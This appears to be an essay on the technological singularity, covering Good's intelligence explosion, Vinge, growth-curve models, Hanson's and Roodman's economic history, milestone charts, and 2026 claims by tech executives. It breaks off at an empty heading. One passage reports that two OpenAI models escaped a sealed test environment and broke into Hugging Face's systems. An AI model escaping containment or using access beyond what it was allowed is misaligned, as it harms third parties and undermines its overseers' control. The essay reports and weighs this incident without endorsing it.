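# The technological singularity as a sequence of milestones, and whether machines smarter than humans would bring other technologies

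## What "technological singularity" means

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances so fast that past trends are no longer a guide to what will happen next. Most writers who use the term expect machines smarter than people to cause it, but some use it to mean a general acceleration of invention that does not depend on such machines. Writers also disagree about whether it would be a single event or a period lasting decades, and about whether anything like it has happened before. Some place it in a series with the spread of farming and of industry. Others expect it to begin a new series, in which machines smarter than humans produce other technologies in quick succession.

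The mathematician John von Neumann usually gets the credit for the word "singularity" in this sense. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about how technology was progressing ever faster and changing the way people live. This gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam's one sentence on the subject gives no date or mechanism and doesn't mention intelligent machines. It is also unclear from the sentence which of the two men chose the word.

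*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the mathematician I. J. Good (1965), introduced the idea of an ultraintelligent machine, defined as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than its human designers and could produce a better machine, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Given the definition, the first step is hard to dispute, but the argument leaves open how much better each machine would be than the last and how long each would take to build. It is therefore as consistent with a series of ever smaller improvements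 as with an explosion.

Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the word to machine intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He used "the Singularity" for the creation of intelligence greater than human, and described it as a point "where our models must be discarded". He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He argued by analogy that change would then be fast. Animals adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection works, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought minds that ran such trials much faster again would leave people as far behind as people have left animals. Vinge read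 von Neumann as having only ordinary progress in mind, and thought this was not enough, because without superhuman minds there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also described how the Singularity might fail to happen: computer hardware would stop improving because nobody could automate its increasingly complex design, and the world would be left with very powerful machines but no further progress.

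### Nine meanings and three families

Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings from the literature. Five concern the course of growth: technology that grows exponentially or faster; technology that speeds up the making of better technology; growing complexity that ends in a crisis; an S-shaped curve whose midpoint is the singularity; and progress that becomes infinite at a finite date, which few if any writers find plausible. Two concern minds: Good's intelligence explosion, and simply the emergence of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work). Another is a prediction horizon, beyond which people cannot foresee events. The last is a shift to a new form of organisation, such as one in which artificial minds succeed humanity. Sandberg found three main groups among these meanings: accelerating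 change, an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence, and a limit on prediction.

A person can accept any one of the three and reject the other two, as models in Sandberg's survey show. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that a fixed number of people do research without help from their machines. In his equations, knowledge then grows by the same amount each year and computer performance rises exponentially. This model has accelerating change, but no machine in it improves itself, and anyone can predict the performance of the next decade's computers from the curve.

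Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, modelled what happens once machines come close to human skill at computer science. In his model, money buys machine researchers, their work makes computing power cheaper at an increasing rate, and the same money then buys more of them. This is an intelligence explosion, but Sandberg points out that it covers one research community, not technology in general. Someone who accepts it can still deny both that technology at large was speeding up beforehand and that forecasting must fail afterwards. The economist Robin Hanson used a standard growth model to work out what would happen to wages and output once machines could replace workers.

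Sandberg cites a market model by Hamacher as an example of a limit on prediction that involves neither clever machines nor technical progress. In the model, price and quantity adjust to each other in turn, and with some supply and demand curves the sequence becomes chaotic. Small errors in the starting figures then grow exponentially, so forecasts are worthless after a certain time.

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) holds that all careful accounts of the singularity include acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. That may be true of the typical believer, but Eden's own account of the critics includes the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity. He thinks that, on a cosmic scale, the step would matter no more than earlier rises in complexity. Evidence that technology is accelerating therefore does little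 by itself to show that machines will redesign themselves or that the future can't be forecast.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Much of the argument depends on the shape of the growth curve. In the table below, three quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 10% a year, compounded continuously.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic (ceiling 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
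| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| 8 | 2.23 | 5.00 | 2.13 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10.00 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.52 |
| 20 | 7.39 | no value | 5.06 |
| 50 | 148 | no value | 9.66 |

Under exponential growth, the rate stays at 10% a year. The quantity doubles about every seven years and becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size: 10% a year at size 1, 20% at size 2, 40% at size 4. The first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the next one and a quarter. These times keep halving and add up to ten years, so infinitely many doublings fit before year 10. Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then slows as it nears a ceiling. In this example, the yearly increase is largest around year 20, when the quantity reaches half the ceiling. At year 5 the exponential and logistic figures differ by only about 2%, so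 early data rarely show whether a trend has a ceiling.

Of these curves, only the hyperbolic one has a singularity in the mathematical sense. Sandberg describes the general case with the equation X′ = gXᵠ, where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, and g is a constant. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly greater than 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date. Many singularity forecasts don't involve an infinity. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who did most to popularise accelerating change, uses a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. This curve eventually outgrows any ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date.

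Some economists avoid equations with φ above 1 because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg agrees that it is impossible but does not think this rules the equations out, since a model can fit the present well without holding for all time. An infinity in a model marks the point where something the model leaves out must take over. Physicists similarly treat the infinities in the standard equations of gravity as the limit of where the theory applies. With world population, the change has already happened. Several researchers found that a hyperbolic curve fitted the historical figures well and reached an infinite population at a date not far off, but from about 1970 growth fell away from the curve. Although an infinite population was impossible, the formula was still useful as a sign that the existing pattern could not last. It could not be used to predict whether the pattern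 would give way to a smooth slowdown, a collapse, or a faster kind of growth with a different cause.

### One singularity or a sequence

Writers who speak of a sequence can mean different things by it, and one such sequence lies in the past. Hanson divides economic history into eras with very different growth rates, and he treats the arrivals of farming and industry as earlier transitions of the same general type as the one AI might bring. The evidence for and against Hanson's model is historical. Sandberg says it is the only model he surveyed that predicts several past singularities.

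Another sequence consists of steps in what machines can do. It might run from human-level AI, which does about as well as a capable person across most intellectual work, to machines that carry out AI research, and then to superintelligence. Good's argument already has this form, since each machine designs the next. The evidence for this sequence comes from what the machines can do and how much each generation adds to the work on its successor.

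Another possible sequence runs from machine intelligence to all other technologies, including medicines, materials, energy and robots. Good's phrase about the last invention implies this sequence, and Vinge expected developments once thought to be a million years away to happen within a century. For this to happen, a shortage of thinking would also have to be the main thing holding back a given technology. An AI might improve itself quickly and still have to wait years for the results of a clinical trial. Evidence that farming was a singularity in Hanson's sense would not make either of the sequences about machines more likely.

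### The claims of arrival in 2026

In January 2026 the entrepreneur Elon Musk posted that the world had entered the singularity and that "2026 is the year of Singularity", according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock* (2026). Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Musk repeated the claim in late July, adding that AI was "already superhuman at many things". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said on a podcast on July 25, "We are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) noted that, days before Altman's remark, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

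Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a smaller claim. In May he ended a product event by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity", and he later told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that to him the term means "the era that we're in". The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of these executives had defined the word. That is a little unfair to Hassabis, who did give a definition, though his definition makes the claim true whatever machines can do.

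If the word means accelerating change, Musk and Altman are right but have said little that is new. Vinge wrote in 1993 that accelerating technology had already been the central feature of the century. An exponential curve also has no special point where the acceleration begins. The neuroscientist Anil Seth made this objection in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. From any place on such a curve, he argued, the future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat, so feeling that we are at a critical point is not evidence that we are. A hyperbolic curve does have a special date, but to claim that AI is near one, Musk or Altman would need figures showing that the growth rate rises with size.

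By Good's definition, Musk's and Altman's statements were false when they made them. A machine that is "superhuman at many things" still fails Good's test if the best people remain well ahead of it in even one field. Marcus went through ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing Oscar-level screenplays and making Nobel-level discoveries, and counted at most two that AI could do. The count dates from the summer of 2026 and may become outdated.

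The feedback that Good described might start sooner than that, because a machine could surpass people at AI research while it was still poor at other things. Axios found that parts of this loop were in place but that it was not closed, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reported that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the institute where Sandberg worked, had told Business Insider something similar. He saw the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, but in systems that do not keep learning from their work. He compared using them to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". In this sense of the term, we are in the singularity if the first stirrings count, but not if it requires machines that improve their successors with little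 human help.

The prediction-limit meaning is harder to test. Bostrom compared the singularity to the edge of a black hole, which a traveller can cross without noticing anything. If the comparison holds, the fact that daily life in 2026 seems normal neither refutes nor supports Altman. Marcus denied that people had lost the ability to look ahead. Altman's remarks fit this meaning badly, since he went on to forecast that the singularity would be "hugely positive", which nobody could know in advance if the singularity were a real limit on prediction.

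Some news reports define the singularity as a loss of human control. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst interviewed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), disagreed that the Hugging Face break-in was evidence of this, because the models were pursuing a task that people had set them and OpenAI was able to shut them down. The break-in does show that a developer can fail to contain its models during a test, which is serious but well short of technology running beyond anyone's control.

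Marcus thought "foothills" was the safer word, and most of these objections don't apply to it, because Hassabis was describing what comes next. His statement is true only if a singularity follows. In a conversation at Stanford in June, Hassabis said that people would realise it "ten years from now" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

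## Whether agriculture and industry were earlier singularities

The world economy took roughly a quarter of a million years to double when people lived by hunting and gathering, about nine centuries in farming societies, and 15 to 20 years in the industrial era. Almost everyone accepts that growth became much faster, but there are two accounts of how. In one, the economy grew at a steady rate for long periods and twice jumped to a faster one. In the other, growth was speeding up all along, and farming and industry are names for two stretches of a single curve. Writers have used both accounts to argue that another great acceleration could come this century.

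### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took the stepwise view and fitted it to two million years of world output, calling each period of steady doubling a growth mode. His series has 54 points. Most of the figures came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who calculated ancient output from estimates of ancient population. Population is a fair guide to output before the industrial era because most people lived close to subsistence. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted newer population figures of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC.

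The simplest version of the model adds up several exponential curves. Each starts out tiny, grows at its own fixed rate, and dominates the total once it outgrows the one before. Hanson needed four curves for a good fit, and one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, did not match any known era. It seemed to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. He therefore preferred a version with three curves, which combines an old mode x and a new mode y by the formula

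C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

The number a sets how abruptly the new mode takes over. If a is 1, the two modes are added in the ordinary way. If a is large, the total follows whichever mode is bigger, so the switch is sudden. If a is close to 0, the two growth rates blend over a long time. The best fit had a at 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson interprets this to mean that farming displaced hunting because the two competed for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other grow.

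| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over previous mode | Growth in output during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150-fold (over animal brain size) | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold | more than 590-fold |

The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is the pace the fitted curve was approaching, and the world economy has never grown that fast. The transition in the curve is so gradual that its midpoint fell in 2020. The four-curve version gives industry a doubling time of 15 years, which is closer to the economy's actual pace at the time. Hanson used that figure in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for general readers in IEEE Spectrum, where industry grows 60 times as fast as farming. There he called the transitions to farming and industry singularities, meaning overwhelming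 departures from earlier trends. He also pointed out that each transition took less time than the old economy had needed to double once. The transition to farming took a few thousand years, and the transition to industry took a few centuries.

The row for hunting rests on very little evidence. If 10,000 people became 4 million, their number doubled between eight and nine times, and spreading those doublings over two million years gives the quarter of a million years each. Only the estimate of half a million people in 750,000 BC suggests that the pace was steady. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, found what looks like an arithmetical slip in the source of that estimate. The inhabited area multiplied by the stated density comes to 9.65 million people. If that figure is right, there were more people in 750,000 BC than at the dawn of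 farming, and growth in the hunting era was not steady. The starting figure of 10,000 is doubtful too, because it comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of people now living and may leave out people who had no surviving descendants. Roodman returned to some older guesses, which imply a similar average pace but with growth picking up towards the end.

Hanson used De Long's preferred series, which includes an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman objects that goods improved before 1800 as well. Making the allowance only for the later period exaggerates the gap between farming and industry.

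### What two transitions can say about a third

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that its speed-up would resemble one of the earlier ones. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by each of the three speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. According to IEEE Spectrum, output doubled about 26 times between the first proto-humans and the early 2000s. At 2.3 weeks per doubling, the economy would double another 26 times in about 14 months.

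The precision Hanson remarked on in this estimate comes from the choice of model. The four-curve version fits the same history almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but gives possible doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years because it counts the unexplained 58-year curve as a separate mode. The forecast also changed between versions. In a June 1998 mailing-list post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson expected a doubling time between one month and four years. By May 2000 he expected weeks, and the abstract of the final version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* gives "days, not years", with the caveat that the history only weakly suggests this. The IEEE Spectrum article gives a week to a month, but its own numbers imply about three weeks to three months (15 years divided by 250 and by 60).

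The timing of the next transition is even less certain. If the industrial mode multiplied output by as much as hunting or farming did, the transition would have been due in 1976 or 1996. Using the growth of animal brains as the guide gives 2072, and another way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

Hanson tested the model by refitting it to data that stopped in 1900. The four-curve version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The three-curve version, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold. It has also done badly since he published it. The formula makes the growth rate at the midpoint of a transition the average of the old and new rates. For 2020 that is about 5.5% a year, or a doubling every 12 or 13 years. In Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. So growth has not been moving toward the 6.3-year doubling time on which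 the forecast of two weeks was based.

Even with perfect data, there would be only three economic modes and two transitions between them. The remaining ratio compares early human populations with the size of animal brains, which Hanson admits is not obviously a measure of output. The two transitions show that the economy's growth rate can change by a factor of 50 or more, and that people living before the change had no reason to expect it. But two cases are too few to estimate how large a third jump would be, and they are even weaker evidence about whether there will be one, since an economy that had already reached its highest possible growth rate would have the same two jumps in its past.

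In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson looked for archaeological evidence for his model, which implies that growth sped up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, without the sudden "creative explosion" that many archaeologists had placed 50,000 years ago. New finds were consistent with this. Hunters in South Africa had made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan already had many features of later farming villages. But evidence of gradual change is at least as favorable to the view that growth has always followed a single curve.

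### Why machine labour might start a new mode

Hanson's case for machine intelligence as the cause of the next jump is separate from the curve-fitting, and stronger. He starts from diminishing returns: repeatedly improving one part of a system with many parts helps the whole less and less, so an invention that helps one small sector cannot speed up the entire economy. He rules out even very advanced nanotechnology for this reason, because it would mainly cut the capital costs of manufacturing, which are less than a tenth of US output. Wages, by contrast, make up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, and every sector needs people's time and attention, so a machine that could stand in for a worker would ease a shortage in every sector at once.

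Machines have been replacing workers for centuries without any such jump. Hanson's explanation is that automating some tasks has so far made the remaining human tasks more valuable. Mass production of cars ruined saddle makers but raised the pay of car designers. He pictures all tasks as a landscape and the tasks that machines do better as a rising sea. The water climbs a slope gradually for a long time, but if many jobs require about the same level of general ability, they form a plateau, and a small further improvement in machines would let them take over all of those jobs. Hanson expected this to come from whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain, because such a copy would be about as capable as a person at nearly everything. The AI systems of 2026 were developed differently and are far better at some human tasks than at others, so they may take over some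 of the jobs on the plateau before others.

Once machines can do most jobs, Hanson expects several effects to reinforce each other. A factory can produce a machine worker much faster than a family and a school can raise and educate a human one, which he thinks could by itself double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of computing also falls much faster than the economy grows, and the cost of a worker would start to fall at the same rate as computing. Faster growth would then lead to more spending on computers, which would improve them sooner. Hanson's argument requires only human-level ability that is cheap to copy, whereas Vinge defined the Singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

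The pattern of past jumps gives a doubling time of about two weeks, but a calculation Hanson made from a standard growth model does not support that figure. The calculation comes from a separate paper, quoted in a reader's comment under *Testing My Growth Model*. With machine intelligence, growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%, and output doubles every 18 months. A tenfold speed-up would be an enormous change, but 18 months is more than thirty times as long as 2.3 weeks. Hanson says that models of this kind can give much shorter times with other assumptions.

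### Von Foerster's doomsday

The single-curve account became well known in 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, gives it in a convenient rounded form:

N = 215,000 / (2027 − t)

Here N is the number of people in millions and t is the year. The curve is hyperbolic, so it reaches infinity in 2027. Korotayev found that it matches the estimates for the years 1000 to 1970 very closely, and that lists of historical milestones produce curves of almost the same shape.

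| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.2 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 8.0 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 30.7 billion | 7.8 billion |

Under the formula, the yearly growth rate equals 1 divided by the number of years left. Population should have been growing at 0.5% a year in 1827, with 200 years to go, at about 1.6% in 1963, and at about 14% in 2020. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), actual growth peaked in 1963 at about 2.3%, faster than the formula required, and then declined.

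This helps to explain why experts disagree about when the formula failed. Korotayev says population departed from it in the early 1970s, while a historian cited by IBTimes UK says population fell behind it around 1993. The original constants give somewhat lower figures than the rounded ones. Population rose well above the original curve during the rapid growth of the 1960s, and the curve did not catch up until the 1990s, although growth had stopped accelerating about twenty years earlier.

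Von Foerster originally estimated the critical date as 2026.87, or mid-November 2026. The article's title gave this as Friday, 13 November, which was also von Foerster's birthday. When that day passed, a little over 8 billion people were alive. Korotayev credits the article with showing that the old pattern was about to break, as it soon did, but any hyperbola would have implied a break, since none can continue past its critical date.

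### More people, more ideas, more people

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for why the formula fits for a thousand years, building on earlier work by others. Roodman describes the model, and a simple version takes only a few steps.

Suppose output is A × P^(2/3), where A is the level of technology and P is population. The exponent is less than 1 because land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last. Output per person is then A divided by P^(1/3). Kremer assumed the conditions described by Thomas Malthus, in which people raise more children whenever income is above subsistence, until the larger population pushes income back down. Output per person therefore stays the same in the long run, so P must rise in proportion to the cube of A. A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises the population by about 3%.

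The other half of the model concerns where technology comes from. Each person has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, and any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. Twice as many people therefore improve technology at twice the percentage rate. Since population grows three times as fast as technology, its growth rate is also proportional to its size:

dP/dt = P²/C

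The solution is P = C/(T − t), where T is the date at which P becomes infinite. Von Foerster's formula sets C at 215 billion and T at 2027. It gives a growth rate of 0.1% a year for a population of 215 million and 1% for 2.15 billion.

If each person adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, doubling the population raises the growth rate by about 59% instead of 100%, but the model's curve still reaches infinity at a finite date. In this version, acceleration stops only if ideas become so hard to find that each 1% rise in technology increases the research effort needed to maintain the same growth rate by more than 3%. Roodman cites an estimate of 3.1% for the United States between 1930 and 2015. But he points out that Kremer's loop runs only through population. When he also let machinery and skills grow through reinvested output, growth still exploded at this level of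 difficulty and at much higher ones.

The loop in the model broke during the twentieth century, when birth rates fell because people stopped turning extra income into extra children. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s, according to the United Nations figures that Roodman uses. One common explanation is that better technology raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. New ideas then made people richer instead of more numerous. If P stops growing in Kremer's equations, technology improves by a constant percentage each year, and growth becomes exponential instead of hyperbolic. The leading economies have grown roughly exponentially for a long time. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820.

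Tom Davidson, a researcher at the same foundation as Roodman, argued that AI could restore this feedback loop. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run that foundation, summarises the argument in *A note on historical economic growth*. A society with machine workers can use extra output to build more of them, whatever its birth rate, and the added workers have more ideas, which raise output again. Davidson found that most mainstream growth models lead to explosive growth if machines can do all the work of research and production. Automating research alone would probably be enough, and growth could start to pick up before either was fully automated.

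A simple case shows why. Let N be the number of machine workers, let each produce an amount A, and let a fixed share of output go into building more machine workers. N then grows at a percentage rate proportional to A. Better technology raises A, which makes the workforce grow faster, and a larger workforce improves technology further. Even if ideas become much harder to find, growth keeps accelerating, though the acceleration comes later and is less steep. This feedback loop is stronger than the one in Kremer's model, where limited land reduced how much each extra worker could add to output.

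It is stronger partly because the simple case leaves out the energy, materials and space that machine workers need, and because a task that machines cannot do may hold back all the rest. Davidson's argument shows what would follow if machines could replace people completely. Karnofsky notes that this argument does not depend on the history of farming and industry, though he thinks a history of accelerating growth would make it more believable.

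### Testing the single curve

Roodman applied the single-curve idea to economic output, with more careful statistics than anyone had used before. His model can be written roughly as

growth rate = s × Yᴮ + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest and how well, and δ allows for decay. B measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is anything above 0, output can reach infinity at a finite date. Using figures from 10,000 BC onwards, he estimated B at 0.55, give or take 0.05. This means that, apart from decay, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by almost half. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports a similar range, from 0.5 to 0.75.

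In Roodman's preferred version of the model, the median year for infinite output is 2047. Other selections of the data give 2041 and 2060. The model puts the chance that output never explodes at about 1 in 10⁶⁹. This estimate accounts for random shocks but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, output collapsed to zero just as the explosion was starting. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than standard theory suggests, and that the instability could lead to either explosion or collapse.

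Dates extrapolated from past growth have a poor record. The hyperbola that Hanson fitted for comparison went to infinity in 2004. When Roodman ran his own method on De Long's figures up to 2000, the median predicted date was 2022. According to AI Impacts, growth between about AD 0 and 500 pointed to an explosion between 1700 and 2000.

The curve's errors also follow a pattern. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 climbed further and further above the model's predictions, and since 1960 it has sunk steadily below them. If the curve were right apart from random shocks, the errors should be scattered. A sudden jump followed by a steady pace would produce runs of errors like these. Roodman acknowledges this and says that growth may be best seen as episodic.

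Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, criticized the single curve more broadly, arguing that most estimates of growth before modern times are too poor to show any pattern. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, for example, seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman used the same book for his population series but gave the oldest figures less weight. When Garfinkel fitted the curve only to population data up to 1700, the exponent was between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes 0, which corresponds to exponential growth. Archaeological estimates based on radiocarbon dates, which do not depend on the usual population tables, were if anything slightly inconsistent with steady acceleration.

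He also finds it plausible that the industrial revolution was a one-off change, though he does not hold this view firmly or consider it much more likely than a single noisy curve. Earlier economies ran on plants and muscle, nearly everyone worked on the land, few people could read, and organised research hardly existed. All of this changed within a few centuries. He finds it hard to believe that the main difference between 10,000 BC and 1950 was the number of people having ideas. Much of the growth in farming societies came from clearing land and from the spread of crops and animals, which Kremer's model leaves out or treats as invention. Garfinkel mentions the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which expanding trade raised English wages until it paid to replace workers with machines, and cheap coal was available to run them. These causes could together produce a single large jump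 without a long acceleration beforehand.

In the comments under Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data but not the conclusion. The older figures have output growing about fivefold between AD 0 and 1700. If it had grown at that rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have increased 13,000-fold, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if output only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is plausible. An error in the estimate of the Roman-era population could therefore create or remove the whole acceleration. Christiano argued that even without this period, growth clearly accelerated for centuries after 1500, when the data are best. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would look the same.

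Christiano also argued that the single curve deserves some credit for its simplicity. Hanson's hyperbola had an average error of 10%, compared with 1.8% for his four exponentials, but the exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three. More adjustable numbers nearly always improve a fit. Roodman objects that the growth modes lack a mechanism. Taken literally, Hanson's equations imply that the seeds of farming and industry already existed two million years ago and just needed time to grow. Hanson suggests that a faster mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size or density. This is plausible, but it is not part of the model he fitted.

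On balance, the evidence favours some kind of jump around the industrial revolution, mainly because the errors in Roodman's own fit come in runs. It favours neither account for the period before 1500. The choice between the accounts matters less for the future than the long debate over it suggests. Garfinkel thinks there is less reason to expect an explosion than the single curve implies. Yet he says someone who fully believed in the jumps, and had only their number to go on, should still put the odds of at least one more above 50%.

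### The long nineteenth century

The statistician Cosma Shalizi claimed in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the singularity has already happened. He said it was the industrial revolution, or the "long nineteenth century", and was over by the end of 1918. In his account, that period had everything people expect of a singularity: technology that grew exponentially and unpredictably, a disorienting change in how people lived and thought, the conquest of distance, and a merging of people with machines. He also identified the market and modern bureaucracy as vast inhuman systems that process information and keep expanding.

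If a singularity is a period of accelerating change, Shalizi is right, and his dates are reasonable. In Hanson's four-curve version, growth leaves the farming pace around 1730 and the industrial mode takes over in 1903. The growth of markets and bureaucracies also fits another of Sandberg's nine meanings, a shift to a new form of organisation. Farming fits the acceleration definition even better, since it sped up growth more. But with a doubling time of 900 years, output grows by only a little over 2% in a generation, so few farmers could have noticed.

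The nineteenth century was only partly a limit on prediction. Shalizi says that even geniuses could not extrapolate technology over the long term, and it is hard to imagine anyone in 1750 describing the world of 1918. Total output was more predictable, at least once the change was well under way. Hanson's four-curve model, fitted only to data up to 1900, came within about 5% of the growth of the next hundred years. He chose the form of the model with hindsight, so this is not a true forecast, but it does show that the earlier data contained useful information about growth in the next century.

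Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues instead that history contains no true singularities. He classes writing, printing, the Black Death, the exchange of crops and diseases after 1492, the industrial revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet as "phase transitions", rapid changes that societies eventually brought under control with new laws and institutions. The industrial revolution came in waves, and politics and resources limited it throughout. His standard is stricter than Shalizi's, because he requires a true singularity to make existing trends and tools of government useless. But a change that institutions took a century to absorb could have been out of control for everyone who lived through it. Makrehchi also leaves out farming, which began before there were any governments to respond.

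Neither farming nor industry was an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. Steam engines, for example, did not design better steam engines. Kremer's loop is a kind of feedback, but it worked by adding more human minds of about the same ability. Shalizi's markets and bureaucracies calculate constantly, but he says they are not intelligent in the way that people are.

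## Lists of historical milestones and the dates drawn from them

Figures for economic output are poor before modern times, and there are none for the time before people. Some writers have therefore looked for acceleration by listing the great turning points of the past and measuring the gaps between them. If the gaps shrink regularly enough, these writers can calculate when the gaps will reach zero. The best-known list runs from the Big Bang to the internet. Its compiler thinks it shows that change is about to slow down, but Kurzweil used it to argue that a singularity is near.

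### Modis's 28 milestones

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), the physicist and forecasting consultant Theodore Modis compiled a list of milestones from thirteen sets of dates, including Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" and a list from the Nobel prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. The sets contained 302 events in total. Modis plotted these on a histogram whose time intervals get wider the further back they lie, and the events fell into 28 clusters. He treated each cluster as one "canonical" milestone and gave it roughly the average date of its members. The sixth milestone, dated 430 million years ago, combines the Cambrian explosion of animal life with the first land plants, trees, insects and reptiles. The last, dated 1995, combines the internet with the sequencing of the human genome.

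Modis wanted to know how much complexity each milestone had added to the world. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and then assumed that all 28 were equally important. It follows that

complexity added = I / (years until the next milestone)

where I is the same for every milestone. With I set to 1, the Renaissance scores 0.003, because the industrial revolution came 316 years later. The modern physics of around 1900 scores 0.02, because nuclear energy and the transistor came 50 years later. Nothing about the milestone itself affects its score. If nuclear energy and the transistor had taken until 2000 to arrive, electricity and the aeroplane would have added half as much complexity on this measure. What Modis calls complexity is really the number of milestones per year.

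The dates are also rough. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, admitted that he added the dates to one timeline himself because it came without any, and that another consisted of his own guesses. A third was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Some dates have since changed a lot. The original list puts the origin of spoken language 2.2 million years ago, but the newest version, in Modis (2026), *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, puts it 300,000 years ago. The date for the domestication of fire has changed from 325,000 to 700,000 years ago, so it now comes before *Homo sapiens* instead of after.

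### Kurzweil's countdown chart

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil printed several versions of a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", one of them based on Modis's list. Each dot is a milestone, plotted horizontally by how long ago it happened and vertically by how long the next one took to arrive. In the versions where both scales are logarithmic, so that equal distances stand for equal multiples, the dots lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. The next milestone came around half a million years after an event a million years ago, and around five hundred years after an event a thousand years ago.

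Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005) pointed out that the chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. Extending the line to the previous month implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. This absurd result comes from the horizontal axis, which measures time back from the present. If the gap between one event and the next is always about half the time from the first event to the present, an event last month must be followed by another within a couple of weeks, whatever year someone reads the chart. Such a line puts the singularity at the present day. To get a future date, one has to count back from later years instead and find which year makes the dots fit best.

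### Korotayev's formula

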